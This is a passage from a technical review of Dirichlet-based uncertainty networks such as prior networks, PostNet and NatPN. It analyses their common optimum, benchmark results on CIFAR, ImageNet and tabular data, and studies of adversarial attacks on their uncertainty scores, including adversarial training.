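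The choices that look like matters of principle in the original papers therefore reduce to one number, λ. A prior network with a target evidence of 100 corresponds to λ = 0.01, while PostNet's λ of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a target evidence of 100,000. The best output on in-distribution data is always α_c = 1 + P(c|x)/λ, the formula derived earlier for a prior network without outliers. The networks differ in what constrains precision on other inputs: outliers for a prior network, a density for PostNet and NatPN, and nothing for belief matching. A reverse-KL prior network whose outlier loss has zero weight is therefore a belief-matching network, and so is a PostNet without its flows. This means the two tabular ablations above tested belief matching, which failed in both.

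(The table in which Shen and colleagues classify the methods lists PostNet with a single flow and NatPN with several. It is the other way round, as their own appendix describes.)

The shared optimum is also a reason not to interpret precision as how much a network knows, because the optimal precision on in-distribution data is K + 1/λ whether the network trained on a thousand examples or a million. Shen and colleagues trained the networks on growing samples of real data and found that mutual information on test inputs hardly changed while accuracy rose. Collecting more data should therefore improve these networks' predictions, but not lower the epistemic uncertainty they report on familiar inputs.

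### Precision as an energy score

If precision doesn't measure knowledge, it may still work as a detector. Shen and colleagues point out that it is closely related to a standard one. Liu and colleagues had proposed scoring an input by its energy,

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_c),

where the z_c are the outputs of an ordinary classifier's last layer. Familiar inputs should have low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. When a Dirichlet network computes α_c = exp(z_c), the sum is the precision, so E = −ln α₀. Ranking inputs by precision and ranking them by energy are then the same operation, and AUROC is identical.

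The training methods are also similar. Liu and colleagues add two squared penalties to cross-entropy, one for in-distribution inputs whose energy is above a threshold and one for outliers whose energy is below another. For a prior network with ten classes and a target evidence of 100, the corresponding thresholds are −ln 100 = −4.6 for in-distribution inputs and −ln 10 = −2.3 for outliers. The penalties then apply to in-distribution inputs with precision below 100 and outliers with precision above 10, and leave other values unconstrained, whereas a prior network is trained to keep precision near its two targets. The resemblance is weaker for PostNet, whose precision comes from a density and not directly from the outputs of the last layer.

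Two further experiments support this reading. In one, Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and found that each smaller value improved detection, averaged over four outlier sets. Lowering λ across this range raises the target evidence from 10 to 10,000, which widens the gap between familiar inputs and the flat Dirichlet. Detection improved as λ moved further from 1, the value that matches Bayes' rule. Charpentier and colleagues had described PostNet as fairly insensitive to λ, which may be true near the very small value they used.

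In the other experiment, Shen and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet loss with plain regression, which minimises

L = ‖ln α − ln(1 + e_y/λ)‖².

With λ = 0.0001, the targets for the ten values of ln α are 9.2 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This loss contains no probability distribution over the simplex, yet the networks detected unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs about as well as before. This was not guaranteed, because the two losses have different optima where classes overlap. For an input that belongs to either of two classes with equal probability, the Dirichlet loss has its optimum at a precision of 10,010. The regression averages logarithms, so its optimum has an α of about 100 for each of the two classes and a precision of 208. The difference seems to have mattered little on CIFAR images, most of which clearly belong to one class.

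### The comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues then compared the networks under the same conditions. They used VGG16 and ResNet18 encoders, official code where it existed, a default λ of 0.0001 and five runs per method. They trained the prior network with CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10, and with TinyImageNet as outliers for CIFAR-100. The test outliers were SVHN, FashionMNIST, TinyImageNet and in-distribution images corrupted by blurring, shuffling pixels or changing the contrast. Every test set had 10,000 images.

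The table gives AUROC in percent with differential entropy as the score. The averages were calculated here from the published values.

| Network | Outliers | Density | SVHN | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted | Average for CIFAR-10 | Average for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | no | no | 97.0 | 93.3 | 87.7 | 98.3 | 94.1 | 67.9 |
| Evidential deep learning | no | no | 96.5 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 93.1 | 66.5 |
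| PostNet | no | yes | 95.5 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 97.8 | 92.7 | 70.4 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | yes | no | 77.6 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| NatPN | no | yes | 67.0 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 54.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the two controls did best. PostNet was within one and a half points of them, but the prior network trailed belief matching by 14 points and NatPN trailed it by 31. Shen and colleagues describe the methods as comparable whichever extra component they use. That is reasonably accurate for CIFAR-100, apart from NatPN, because the other four averages lie within four points of one another and some individual scores vary by ten points between runs. But it overrates the extra components on CIFAR-10, where the prior network and NatPN did clearly worse than networks without them.

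The sweep over λ used the same four outlier sets as the final test, and the default is the best value in the sweep. This weakens the comparison, particularly for the controls, because the scores of networks that depend strongly on λ may be somewhat optimistic. Reusing the sets could not alone explain a gap of 14 or 31 points, but it could explain the small lead over PostNet.

NatPN's AUROC on SVHN was 17.8%, far below chance, with mutual information as the score, but 67.0% with differential entropy. Both results are possible if the network assigns unfamiliar images more evidence than familiar ones but divides it among several classes. For example, if a familiar image gets Dirichlet parameters (11,1,1) and an unfamiliar one gets (20,20,20), mutual information is 0.065 for the familiar image and 0.016 for the unfamiliar one, which is the wrong order. Differential entropy is −3.14 and −2.93,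 which is the right order, because it also reflects how the evidence is divided among the classes. If this is what happened, NatPN's density was misleading and its class probabilities partly made up for it. In the original NatPN paper's tests, its AUROC on SVHN was well above chance, so it may also have been trained badly in the rerun, where its accuracy was only 83.2%, against 88.7% for belief matching.

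### What went wrong with the prior network

The prior network's scores are also far below those reported by its designers, Malinin and Gales. With the same training outliers and mutual information as the score, they got 98.2% on SVHN and 95.7% on TinyImageNet, while Shen and colleagues got 72.6% and 74.0%. The CIFAR-100 experiment is stronger evidence of a training problem. Outlier training normally succeeds on the outliers it uses, but this network was trained with TinyImageNet as its outliers and still did worst on that data set, at 63.1%. Belief matching, which was not trained on TinyImageNet, scored 70.2% on it.

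In an appendix, Shen and colleagues traced the discrepancy to batch normalisation. They trained the prior network using VGG16 and ResNet encoders with and without batch normalisation layers, and detection improved without them. They suggest that this also explains why other papers, including the PostNet paper, had failed to reproduce the original results. Batch normalisation may also have affected the rerun described earlier, in which a prior network with CIFAR-100 outliers fell slightly behind an ensemble on SVHN, because that network's VGG16 encoder used it.

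They do not say why these layers interfere. It may be because batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics to rescale features during training, but stored averages afterwards. If familiar images and outliers arrive in separate batches, each group is rescaled by its own statistics in training but by shared averages afterwards, which can shift the boundary between them. One could test this by mixing both kinds of images in every batch, or by using a normalisation method that does not depend on the batch.

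Model selection may have contributed. The losses on familiar images and outliers conflicted and fluctuated, so Shen and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure how well a network separates outliers from familiar images, so that checkpoint may have been poor at it. The comparison is good evidence that prior networks are fragile, but weak evidence about what outliers contribute to one that trains properly.

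The same appendix contains a test of PostNet with a two-dimensional latent space. The flow correctly gave high uncertainty away from the training codes, but the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images among those codes, which is feature collapse. The density was accurate and the space had only two dimensions, so the failure was in the encoder, although Shen and colleagues present it as an example of the difficulty of density estimation in moderate dimensions. The experiment may exaggerate the encoder's failure, since two dimensions leave little room to keep unfamiliar images apart from ten classes.

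### Newer variants

Fisher-EDL, a later version of evidential deep learning, uses the Fisher information of the Dirichlet distribution to adjust the squared-distance loss. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, it averaged 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and 67.5% on CIFAR-100, which was not clearly better than the original.

Ensemble distribution distillation, introduced in 2019, did better. It trains many ordinary classifiers, then trains a single Dirichlet network to assign high density to all their predictions for each training image. With 100 classifiers, it averaged 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 80.9% on CIFAR-100, ten points above the best network in the table. Shen and colleagues propose a variant, Bootstrap Distillation, in which each of the 100 classifiers trains on a random 80% of the data. It averaged 94.5% on CIFAR-10, and its epistemic uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, unlike that of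 the other Dirichlet networks. The final network needs only one forward pass, but building it takes 101 training runs.

Like belief matching, distillation does not constrain the output on unfamiliar inputs, because the Dirichlet network learns the ensemble's disagreement only on training images. In tests by Charpentier and colleagues, an ensemble of ten convolutional networks reached an AUC-PR of 90.0% at separating CIFAR-10 from unscaled house numbers. A network distilled from an ensemble scored 17.8%, the lowest possible value on that test. On the withheld motor conditions, the ensemble scored 50.6% and the distilled network 31.2%. Shen and colleagues tested Bootstrap Distillation only on correctly scaled images, so it is unknown whether it avoids these failures.

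### ImageNet

CIFAR images are small and fall into few classes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared a much wider range of methods on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a ResNet50 encoder and ran each method three times. probly is a software package that gives uncertainty methods a common interface.

The detection test mixed ImageNet images with textures and with photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and scored each image by its epistemic uncertainty. Evidential deep learning and PostNet were among the worst methods. Ensembles and a method that outputs a set of distributions were among the best, and both clearly beat an ordinary single network. A separate test measured each network's accuracy after it rejected the inputs it was least certain about, averaged over all rejection rates. The ordinary network was hard to beat on this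 test, and evidential deep learning and PostNet consistently scored below it.

These results weaken the case for both the control and the density. Evidential deep learning was close to the best Dirichlet networks on CIFAR-10, but that success did not carry over to a larger task. PostNet failed in the same way despite its density. The benchmark does not show what outlier training would have achieved, because the results that Hofman and colleagues discuss for these tasks do not single out prior networks or NatPN.

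The number of classes is one possible cause, since the prior dilutes the prediction more when there are more classes, as it did for prior networks with 100 classes. On ImageNet, PostNet needs evidence of 998 for the correct class to give it a probability of 50%. For a perfectly clear image, the best possible output gives the correct class a probability of 9.2% with λ = 0.01 and 90.9% with λ = 0.0001. Rerunning the benchmark with a smaller prior value or a smaller λ would test whether this explains the result.

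### Does "only because" survive?

The strong claim does not hold for photographs. Belief matching is a reverse-KL prior network without outliers and a PostNet without a density, and it averaged 94.1% on CIFAR-10. Even an ordinary classifier reached 87% to 91% on the CIFAR-10 tests of Malinin and Gales in 2018. This is probably because a network trained on photographs learns to respond to parts of its classes, such as wheels and fur. A house number contains few of them, so the outputs and the precision stay low even though the training loss doesn't require it. Trained image classifiers tend to behave this way, but the ImageNet results show that they don't always.

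The claim is closer to true for PostNet on tabular data. The table compares PostNet with the ensemble of ten networks in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments, using AUC-PR with precision or variance as the score.

| Known data | Unfamiliar data | PostNet | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KMNIST | 94.6 | 96.5 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Segment | Withheld class | 98.1 | 58.1 |
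| Sensorless Drive | Withheld classes | 88.7 | 50.6 |

PostNet and the ensemble were within two points of each other on all three image tasks, but PostNet led by about 40 points on the tabular tasks. A network trained on tabular data has no rich visual features to rely on, and its outputs can keep growing outside the region of the training data. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect on artificial data, using a training set of three clusters of points in a plane. The prior network, which uses outliers, and PostNet and NatPN, which use a density, could distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, while belief matching, the control, could not.

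For photographs, the best estimate of the effect of training outliers comes from comparing two papers. By mutual information, belief matching scored 97.5% on SVHN, almost level with the prior network of Malinin and Gales, and 87.4% on TinyImageNet, eight points behind it. The experiments differ in code, encoder and image processing, so the gap is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because TinyImageNet resembles the CIFAR-100 images used as training outliers, while SVHN's house numbers are easy to recognise as unfamiliar without such training.

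### Running the ablation

Reproducing the control takes little extra work. For a prior network, it means setting the weight of the outlier loss to zero. For PostNet or NatPN, it means replacing the flows with a layer that outputs ln α directly, while keeping the encoder, latent size and training data. The comparison should also include an ordinary classifier scored by its energy, since it needs no Dirichlet distribution.

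The reduced network needs its own search over λ and learning rate, again without the test outliers, because the best values for the full network may not work well for it. If accuracy still differs by more than a few points, as it did on Sensorless Drive, the detection scores are not comparable. The prior network should be run with and without batch normalisation. Every network should be run with more than one encoder, given the 20-point spread for PostNet. The results should include precision, mutual information, differential entropy and the highest class probability, since NatPN moved from below chance to above it when only the score changed.

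## Testing the uncertainty scores under adversarial perturbation

The tests so far took their unfamiliar inputs from ordinary data sets and averaged the results. A score can do well on average and still change sharply when an input changes slightly. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, small by some measure, that is optimised to make the network fail. If such a change can switch a warning on or off, the warning offers little protection against an attacker. It is then also doubtful that the score measures familiarity, since a picture of a ship is still a picture of a ship when its pixels change by a few shades.

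Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four Dirichlet networks: PostNet, a prior network, an evidential network and a network distilled from five ordinary classifiers. Three of the five authors had designed PostNet, so its poor results do not come from a rival group. The figures below are from the first version, dated October 2020. The three negative conclusions, about correct predictions, attacked inputs and unfamiliar inputs, are the same in the 2021 conference version.

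### Two objectives and one radius

A label attack tries to change the predicted class. Within a radius ε of the input x, it looks for the input x′ with the highest cross-entropy for the correct class y:

maximise −ln(α_y(x′)/α₀(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

An uncertainty attack ignores the label and perturbs the input within the same radius to change the differential entropy H(α(x′)). It raises the entropy of an ID input so that the network rejects it, or lowers the entropy of an OOD input so that the network accepts it. An attacker might raise entropy to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms, or lower it to get an input past them.

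Kopetzki and colleagues scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 and used radii from 0.1 to 4. They define the radius in two ways, as the largest change to any single value or as the Euclidean length of the whole change. Only the Euclidean definition fits the results. If the radius limited single values, a radius of 1 would let an attacker turn any image into any other, yet at that radius the networks still classified about nine in ten MNIST digits correctly. Because the same radius can be a relatively large change on one dataset and a small one on another, the table spreads the change evenly over all values of an input and gives the change per value as a share of the full range.

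| Data | Values per input | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 14% |
| Sensorless Drive | 49 | 1.4% | 7% | 57% |
| Segment | 18 | 2.4% | 12% | 94% |

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 amounts to about two of the 255 brightness levels per value, which nobody would notice. On Segment, a radius of 4 can replace almost the entire input, so the perturbation is no longer small.

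Some of the networks detected unfamiliar inputs poorly even before any attack. The prior network used CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10, as Malinin and Gales had done, but its AUROC on SVHN was only 62.4% by differential entropy and 45.6% by precision. They had reached 98.2% by mutual information. Its VGG16 encoder contained batch normalisation, which Shen and colleagues later linked to failures of this kind. Kopetzki and colleagues also give 10 as the usual target concentration for the correct class. With ten classes, this gives a precision of 19 for a familiar input and 10 for an outlier, a much narrower gap than in the original experiments.

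### Certainty and correct predictions

Kopetzki and colleagues ran label attacks on the test inputs and computed AUC-PR with the correct predictions as positives, to test whether higher certainty still indicates a correct prediction. On Sensorless Drive at radius 4, PostNet classified 11.3% of the inputs correctly and its AUC-PR was also 11.3%. This confirms that the correct predictions were the positives, because the AUC-PR could not have been below 72% with the mistakes as positives.

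A random certainty score would therefore have an AUC-PR equal to the accuracy, which a label attack lowers by design. PostNet's AUC-PR on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% without an attack to 0.3% at radius 4, but its accuracy had also dropped to 0.3%, so a random score would have done equally well. The informative comparison is between AUC-PR and accuracy at the same radius, so the next table gives the accuracy in brackets after each AUC-PR.

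| Radius | PostNet | Prior network | Distilled network | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 (89.5) | 92.9 (88.2) | 97.6 (86.1) | 97.9 (89.8) |
| 0.1 | 88.6 (73.5) | 77.7 (77.8) | 91.8 (73.9) | 85.9 (71.7) |
| 0.2 | 56.2 (51.7) | 60.5 (68.4) | 78.3 (59.1) | 57.2 (48.8) |
| 0.5 | 7.8 (13.2) | 37.6 (54.0) | 18.1 (20.5) | 10.2 (11.5) |

The prior network's precision was already uninformative at radius 0.1. The other three models' precision stayed somewhat informative up to 0.2, most of all the distilled network's, but no longer was by 0.5. PostNet's AUC-PR of 7.8% at that radius is worse than uninformative. With 13.2% of predictions correct, an uninformative score would get about 13.2%, and the lowest possible AUC-PR is 6.9%. Almost all of PostNet's mistakes had a higher precision than its correct answers. The same happened on Sensorless Drive at radius 0.1, where PostNet's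 accuracy fell from 98.3% to 13.1% and its AUC-PR fell to 7.0%, again just above the minimum.

The inversion follows from the attack's objective, which is to raise the loss. Until the attack changes the predicted class, it lowers the model's confidence in the correct one. After that, it keeps raising the loss by increasing confidence in the wrong class. The model is therefore less confident in its remaining correct predictions than in its new errors.

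The perturbations did less damage on MNIST. At radius 1, the distilled network still had an AUC-PR of 98.2% with an accuracy of 91.6%. PostNet's AUC-PR was 87.9%, already below the chance level of 89.6% set by its accuracy. Reporting an AUROC beside each of these scores would have made them easier to interpret.

### Whether the scores reveal a label attack

A network that misclassifies an attacked input might still assign it high uncertainty. Kopetzki and colleagues tested this by mixing clean inputs with attacked copies and checking whether the attacked ones had higher uncertainty. Because the two groups are the same size, a random ranking would get 50% and the worst possible ranking 30.7%. The table uses differential entropy as the uncertainty score.

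| Data | Network | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PostNet | 63.4 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| | Prior network | 53.3 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 35.4 |
| | Distilled network | 55.8 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| | Evidential network | 48.4 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| MNIST | PostNet | 57.7 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| | Prior network | 67.7 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
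| | Distilled network | 53.4 | 68.5 | 83.9 | 96.0 | 86.3 |
| | Evidential network | 54.8 | 68.5 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Sensorless Drive | PostNet | 47.7 | 36.9 | 48.5 | 85.0 | 99.0 |
| | Prior network | 38.8 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 40.9 | 53.5 |
| | Distilled network | 53.5 | 35.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| | Evidential network | 48.2 | 38.2 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 41.7 |

(The CIFAR-10 rows may in fact show precision. Kopetzki and colleagues print the same 24 numbers for both scores, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

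They conclude that no Dirichlet network reliably indicates label attacks, and suggest that attacked inputs have about the same uncertainty as the originals, which would give scores near 50%. But PostNet's score on CIFAR-10 at radius 4 is 31.2%, half a point above the lowest possible score, so the network was more certain about nearly every attacked image than about the clean ones.

PostNet's formula accounts for much of this. Its concentration parameters cannot fall below 1, so if the attack removes all evidence for the correct class, then α_y = 1 and the loss becomes

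−ln(1/α₀) = ln α₀.

From there on, the attack can raise the loss only by raising the precision. With ten classes, an input in an empty part of the latent space has a flat Dirichlet and a loss of ln 10 = 2.3, while an input with evidence of 1,000 for a wrong class has a loss of ln 1010 = 6.9. A label attack on PostNet therefore moves the input towards the densest region of some other class, even though its objective does not include uncertainty. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the distilled network fell to 31.4% and distillation does not require concentration parameters above 1.

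The MNIST results don't fit the sweeping conclusion. At radius 2, a label attack cut the distilled network's accuracy to 48.8%, and differential entropy detected the attacked digits with an AUC-PR of 96.0%. The prior network reached an AUC-PR of 92.1% at that radius, with an accuracy of 75.3%. Its AUC-PR of 97.1% at radius 0.5 mostly reflects failed attacks, since its accuracy was still 97.4%. A change spread over the whole image may be easy to detect in MNIST because the digits, unlike photographs, have a plain black background.

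How well the scores detect attacks depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. The figures above come from the stronger of two search methods. The weaker one reduced PostNet's accuracy on Sensorless Drive at radius 0.1 almost as far, to 19.6%, but differential entropy then flagged the attacked inputs with an AUC-PR of 98.4%, compared with 47.7% under the stronger method. Testing with only the weaker method would have made differential entropy look nearly perfect at detecting attacks.

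On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, PostNet reached 80.7% with mutual information but 31.2% with precision, probably because of rounding error. The two scores agree to within about a point for the other three networks, and they should agree for PostNet too. When all concentration parameters are at least 1 and the precision is high, the mutual information for ten classes lies between 3.8/α₀ and 4.5/α₀, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as precision does. But Kopetzki and colleagues searched over entropy weights λ from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁷, and the smallest of these pushes the evidence towards ten million. The mutual information is then about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which the computer obtains by subtracting numbers near 16. They used PyTorch, whose default 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart at that size, so the result may consist of rounding error. When λ is small, ranking inputs by precision or computing the mutual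 information with 64-bit numbers should avoid this problem.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs under an uncertainty attack

The uncertainty attacks are the most relevant to OOD detection. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked either the ID inputs or the OOD inputs and left the other group unchanged. They obtained the following AUC-PR for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with differential entropy as the score.

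| Network | No attack | ID, 0.1 | ID, 0.5 | ID, 4 | OOD, 0.1 | OOD, 0.5 | OOD, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 | 18.1 |
| Prior network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Distilled network | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 15.4 | 72.0 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 58.2 | 34.6 | 21.0 |

The recurring 15.4%, the minimum in the table, is the lowest possible AUPR for these two test sets if the CIFAR-10 images are the positives. The network therefore rated every house number as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image, whereas an uninformative score would have given about 27.8%. According to the study's text, the OOD inputs are the positives, but the lowest possible AUPR would then be 50.8%.

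When the ID images were attacked at radius 0.5, three of the four networks had an AUC-PR below chance. The distilled network's AUC-PR was about chance, at 28.9%, but its AUROC was 29.3%, far below the 50% expected by chance. The AUROC of the other networks was between 13.8% and 30.2%. AUC-PR can stay near chance if a small group of images keeps its high certainty, even when the rest of the ranking is reversed.

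The class predictions broke down at about the same distance. A label attack of radius 0.5 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.2% for PostNet and 20.5% for the distilled network. So the classifier is about as fragile as the uncertainty score, and the score doesn't protect against the classifier's failures.

Detection again held up better on handwritten digits. Kopetzki and colleagues tested MNIST against KMNIST, with equally many images in each group. When they attacked the MNIST digits at radius 0.5, AUC-PR fell only from 99.6% to 97.8% for the prior network and from 99.3% to 97.8% for the distilled network. PostNet's fell from 94.5% to 91.1%. All three dropped towards the floor by radius 4.

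On the tabular data, two of the four networks scored below chance even without an attack. Kopetzki and colleagues trained the prior network with a real withheld class as its outliers, not with noise as in the tests described earlier, and tested it on other withheld classes. It scored 32.3% on Sensorless Drive, where chance is 44%, and 34.8% on Segment, where chance is 50%, so training on one withheld class evidently did little to help it detect others. The distilled network scored 31.7% and 31.5%. The other two networks scored well above chance before the attack. An attack of radius 0.1 on the ID inputs reduced PostNet's scores from 74.5% and 99.0% to 39.8% and 80.7%, and the evidential network's from 66.5% and 92.5% to 30.5% and 67.2%.

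### PostNet's apparent recovery

Only PostNet seems to improve again as the perturbation of tabular data grows. When Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the withheld motor conditions to make them look familiar, PostNet's AUC-PR fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at radius 0.5, then rose to 82.6% at radius 2 and 99.4% at radius 4. They attribute the good scores at large radii to PostNet's density.

A worst-case score cannot improve with the radius, though, because every perturbation within radius 0.5 is also within radius 4. The rise to 99.4% therefore means that the search failed to find more damaging perturbations that exist. The density does explain why it failed. A large step can move the latent code far from all training data, where the evidence is practically zero and the Dirichlet is flat. Small movements there hardly change the entropy, so the search has almost no gradient to follow back. The same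 effect appears in the label attacks on Sensorless Drive, where PostNet's accuracy rose from 4.0% at radius 0.5 to 11.3% at radius 4, close to the 12.5% that a network with eight classes gets by always predicting the same one.

When the attack aims at the ID inputs instead, the recovery is an artefact of the metric. With precision as both target and score, PostNet's results on Sensorless Drive were:

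| Radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR | 77.4 | 39.6 | 31.7 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| AUROC | 87.2 | 48.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The AUROC shows that from radius 1 the network ranked practically every attacked familiar input below the unfamiliar ones. The AUC-PR nevertheless rises to 44.4%, which is exactly chance, because the test set combines a fifth of the data from the eight known classes with all the data from the two withheld classes, so 44.4% of it is familiar. Ties produce this number. If the attacked inputs all have zero evidence, they all have a precision of 8 and tie for last place. Any threshold that accepts one of them then accepts the whole test set, and the usual stepwise calculation of AUC-PR returns the share of familiar inputs in it. A network that got the ranking completely wrong therefore looks merely uninformative, and better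 than it did at radius 0.5.

Testers could prevent both misreadings by reporting AUROC beside AUC-PR and by giving, for each radius, the worst score found at that radius or any smaller one. In the attack on the withheld motor conditions, PostNet's score would then be at most 32.1% at every radius from 0.5 upwards.

These results don't contradict the theorem about PostNet-like densities. It guarantees low evidence for inputs far enough from the data, and the scores at radius 4 are consistent with that. But it doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve close to the data, or by stopping before the empty region.

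### Worst cases and ordinary use

The attacks use the network's gradients, so the attacker needs the network or a good copy of it. The results apply directly where such attackers exist. Malware detection is an obvious example, though the attacker there has to keep the program working and cannot change its features at will. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, includes behaviour under adversarial perturbation among the desirable properties of any uncertainty estimate.

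Other kinds of network have this problem too. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes successful attacks on the highest class probability of ordinary classifiers, on ensembles and on dropout sampling, all for networks trained on ImageNet. The attacks corrupt the uncertainty estimates without changing the predicted classes, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice them. Kopetzki and colleagues compared Dirichlet networks only with one another, so their results don't show whether an ordinary classifier or an ensemble would have been more robust at the same radius.

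If nobody is attacking the model, the relevance of these tests depends on the number of input values. If the score changes roughly linearly near an input, with gradient g, the worst perturbation of radius ε changes it by ε‖g‖. Independent random noise with standard deviation σ in every value produces a change with standard deviation σ‖g‖, so noise has about as much effect as the worst case when σ equals ε. For CIFAR-10, matching an attack of radius 0.5 requires noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, which would ruin the picture for a human viewer as well. The attack itself changes each value by only about two brightness levels, so we can infer very little from it about how the score behaves on a grainy photograph.

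For Sensorless Drive, the networks failed at a radius of 0.1. Random noise with the same effect has a standard deviation of 10% of each measurement's range, which a worn sensor could plausibly produce. Real disturbances are also seldom independent. If a temperature change shifts all 49 measurements together, the shift may be much closer to the worst direction than random noise is. The linear estimate is crude, and it ignores how readings are spread within the range. If a few extreme readings set the range, ordinary readings crowd into a small part of it, and even 1.4% of the range can be a large change. Still, an engineer who monitors motors has more reason to worry about these results than someone sorting photographs.

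## Training on perturbed inputs and certifying the result

The attacks in the previous section mostly succeeded against networks that had never trained on perturbed inputs. Two groups added such inputs to the training data, with opposite aims. Malinin and Gales wanted a prior network to become uncertain when someone tampers with an image. Kopetzki and colleagues wanted the output to stay the same, because a change that people cannot see should not change the answer. They also measured the result with a mathematical guarantee instead of an attack, since an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

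### Perturbed images as outliers

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) starts from the premise that natural photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A prior network can learn about unfamiliar images inside that part from CIFAR-100 outliers, but an adversarial perturbation usually pushes an image outside it, where neither the ID data nor the outliers constrain the network's precision.

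They therefore trained one prior network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as outliers, and another with perturbed CIFAR-10 images as additional outliers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) supplied the perturbed images. It moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L).

A single step takes little enough computation to repeat for every training batch. Malinin and Gales drew ε at random so that the network trained on perturbations of many sizes.

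Malinin and Gales tested both networks on FGSM, which takes one step, and on two attacks that take ten small steps, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). The joint success rate is the share of attacks that both change the predicted class and escape detection. This rate depends on the detector's threshold, and they report it at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images that the detector rejects.

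Against an ordinary classifier and dropout sampling, BIM and MIM reached joint success rates above 90% with small perturbations. The prior network trained only with CIFAR-100 withstood somewhat larger perturbations, but the rate still rose to 80% at a perturbation of 30 brightness levels. Against the network also trained on FGSM images, the rate peaked at 15%, and FGSM itself failed completely. The error rate on clean images was 8.2% with this extra training and 8.5% without it, and AUROC on SVHN, LSUN and TinyImageNet stayed the same or rose by up to half a point.

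An attacker who knows about the detector can do better by trying to change the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. Malinin and Gales built such an attack by swapping the outputs for the two most likely classes and searching for an input that produces the swapped output. The attack reached the target class in almost every case against the ordinary classifier, but in only about 45% and 40% of cases against the two prior networks. The prior networks' AUROC fell by only about ten points.

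That comparison favoured the prior networks because the two kinds of network faced different attacks. The attack on the ordinary classifier matched the swapped class probabilities, while the attack on the prior networks matched the whole swapped Dirichlet distribution. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales found the second objective harder to optimise and less effective, probably because sharp Dirichlets in different corners of the simplex hardly overlap. They then used the first objective against every network.

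### A wide distribution in the right corner

The 2019 version also changed the target for perturbed images. A flat Dirichlet gives every class the same expected probability, although a perturbed picture of a frog still shows a frog. The reverse KL loss let Malinin and Gales train the network to predict the correct class with high uncertainty. For ten classes, the target concentration parameter of the correct class was 101 on a clean image and 2 on a perturbed one, with 1 for every other class. The target precision was 110 for clean images and 11 for perturbed ones, and the perturbed target gave the correct class a probability of 18%, twice that of any other class.

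This training used only FGSM images as outliers and gave their loss a weight of 30. Under the averaging rule for reverse KL, where clean and barely perturbed images are equally dense, the best evidence for the correct class is (100 + 30 × 1)/31 = 4.2, so the best precision is 14. That is much closer to the target for perturbed images than to the target for clean ones. Small perturbations were also the most common, because Malinin and Gales drew the sizes from the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. Some clean images may therefore also have received low precision.

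They let the attack change each pixel value by up to 30 brightness levels and run for up to 1,000 steps. On the scale of the previous section, that is a Euclidean radius of up to 6.5 on CIFAR-10, larger than any that Kopetzki and colleagues used. The joint success rate reached 50% for an ordinary classifier, for one trained on FGSM images with their correct labels, and for dropout sampling applied to either, compared with 25% for the prior network after 1,000 steps. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

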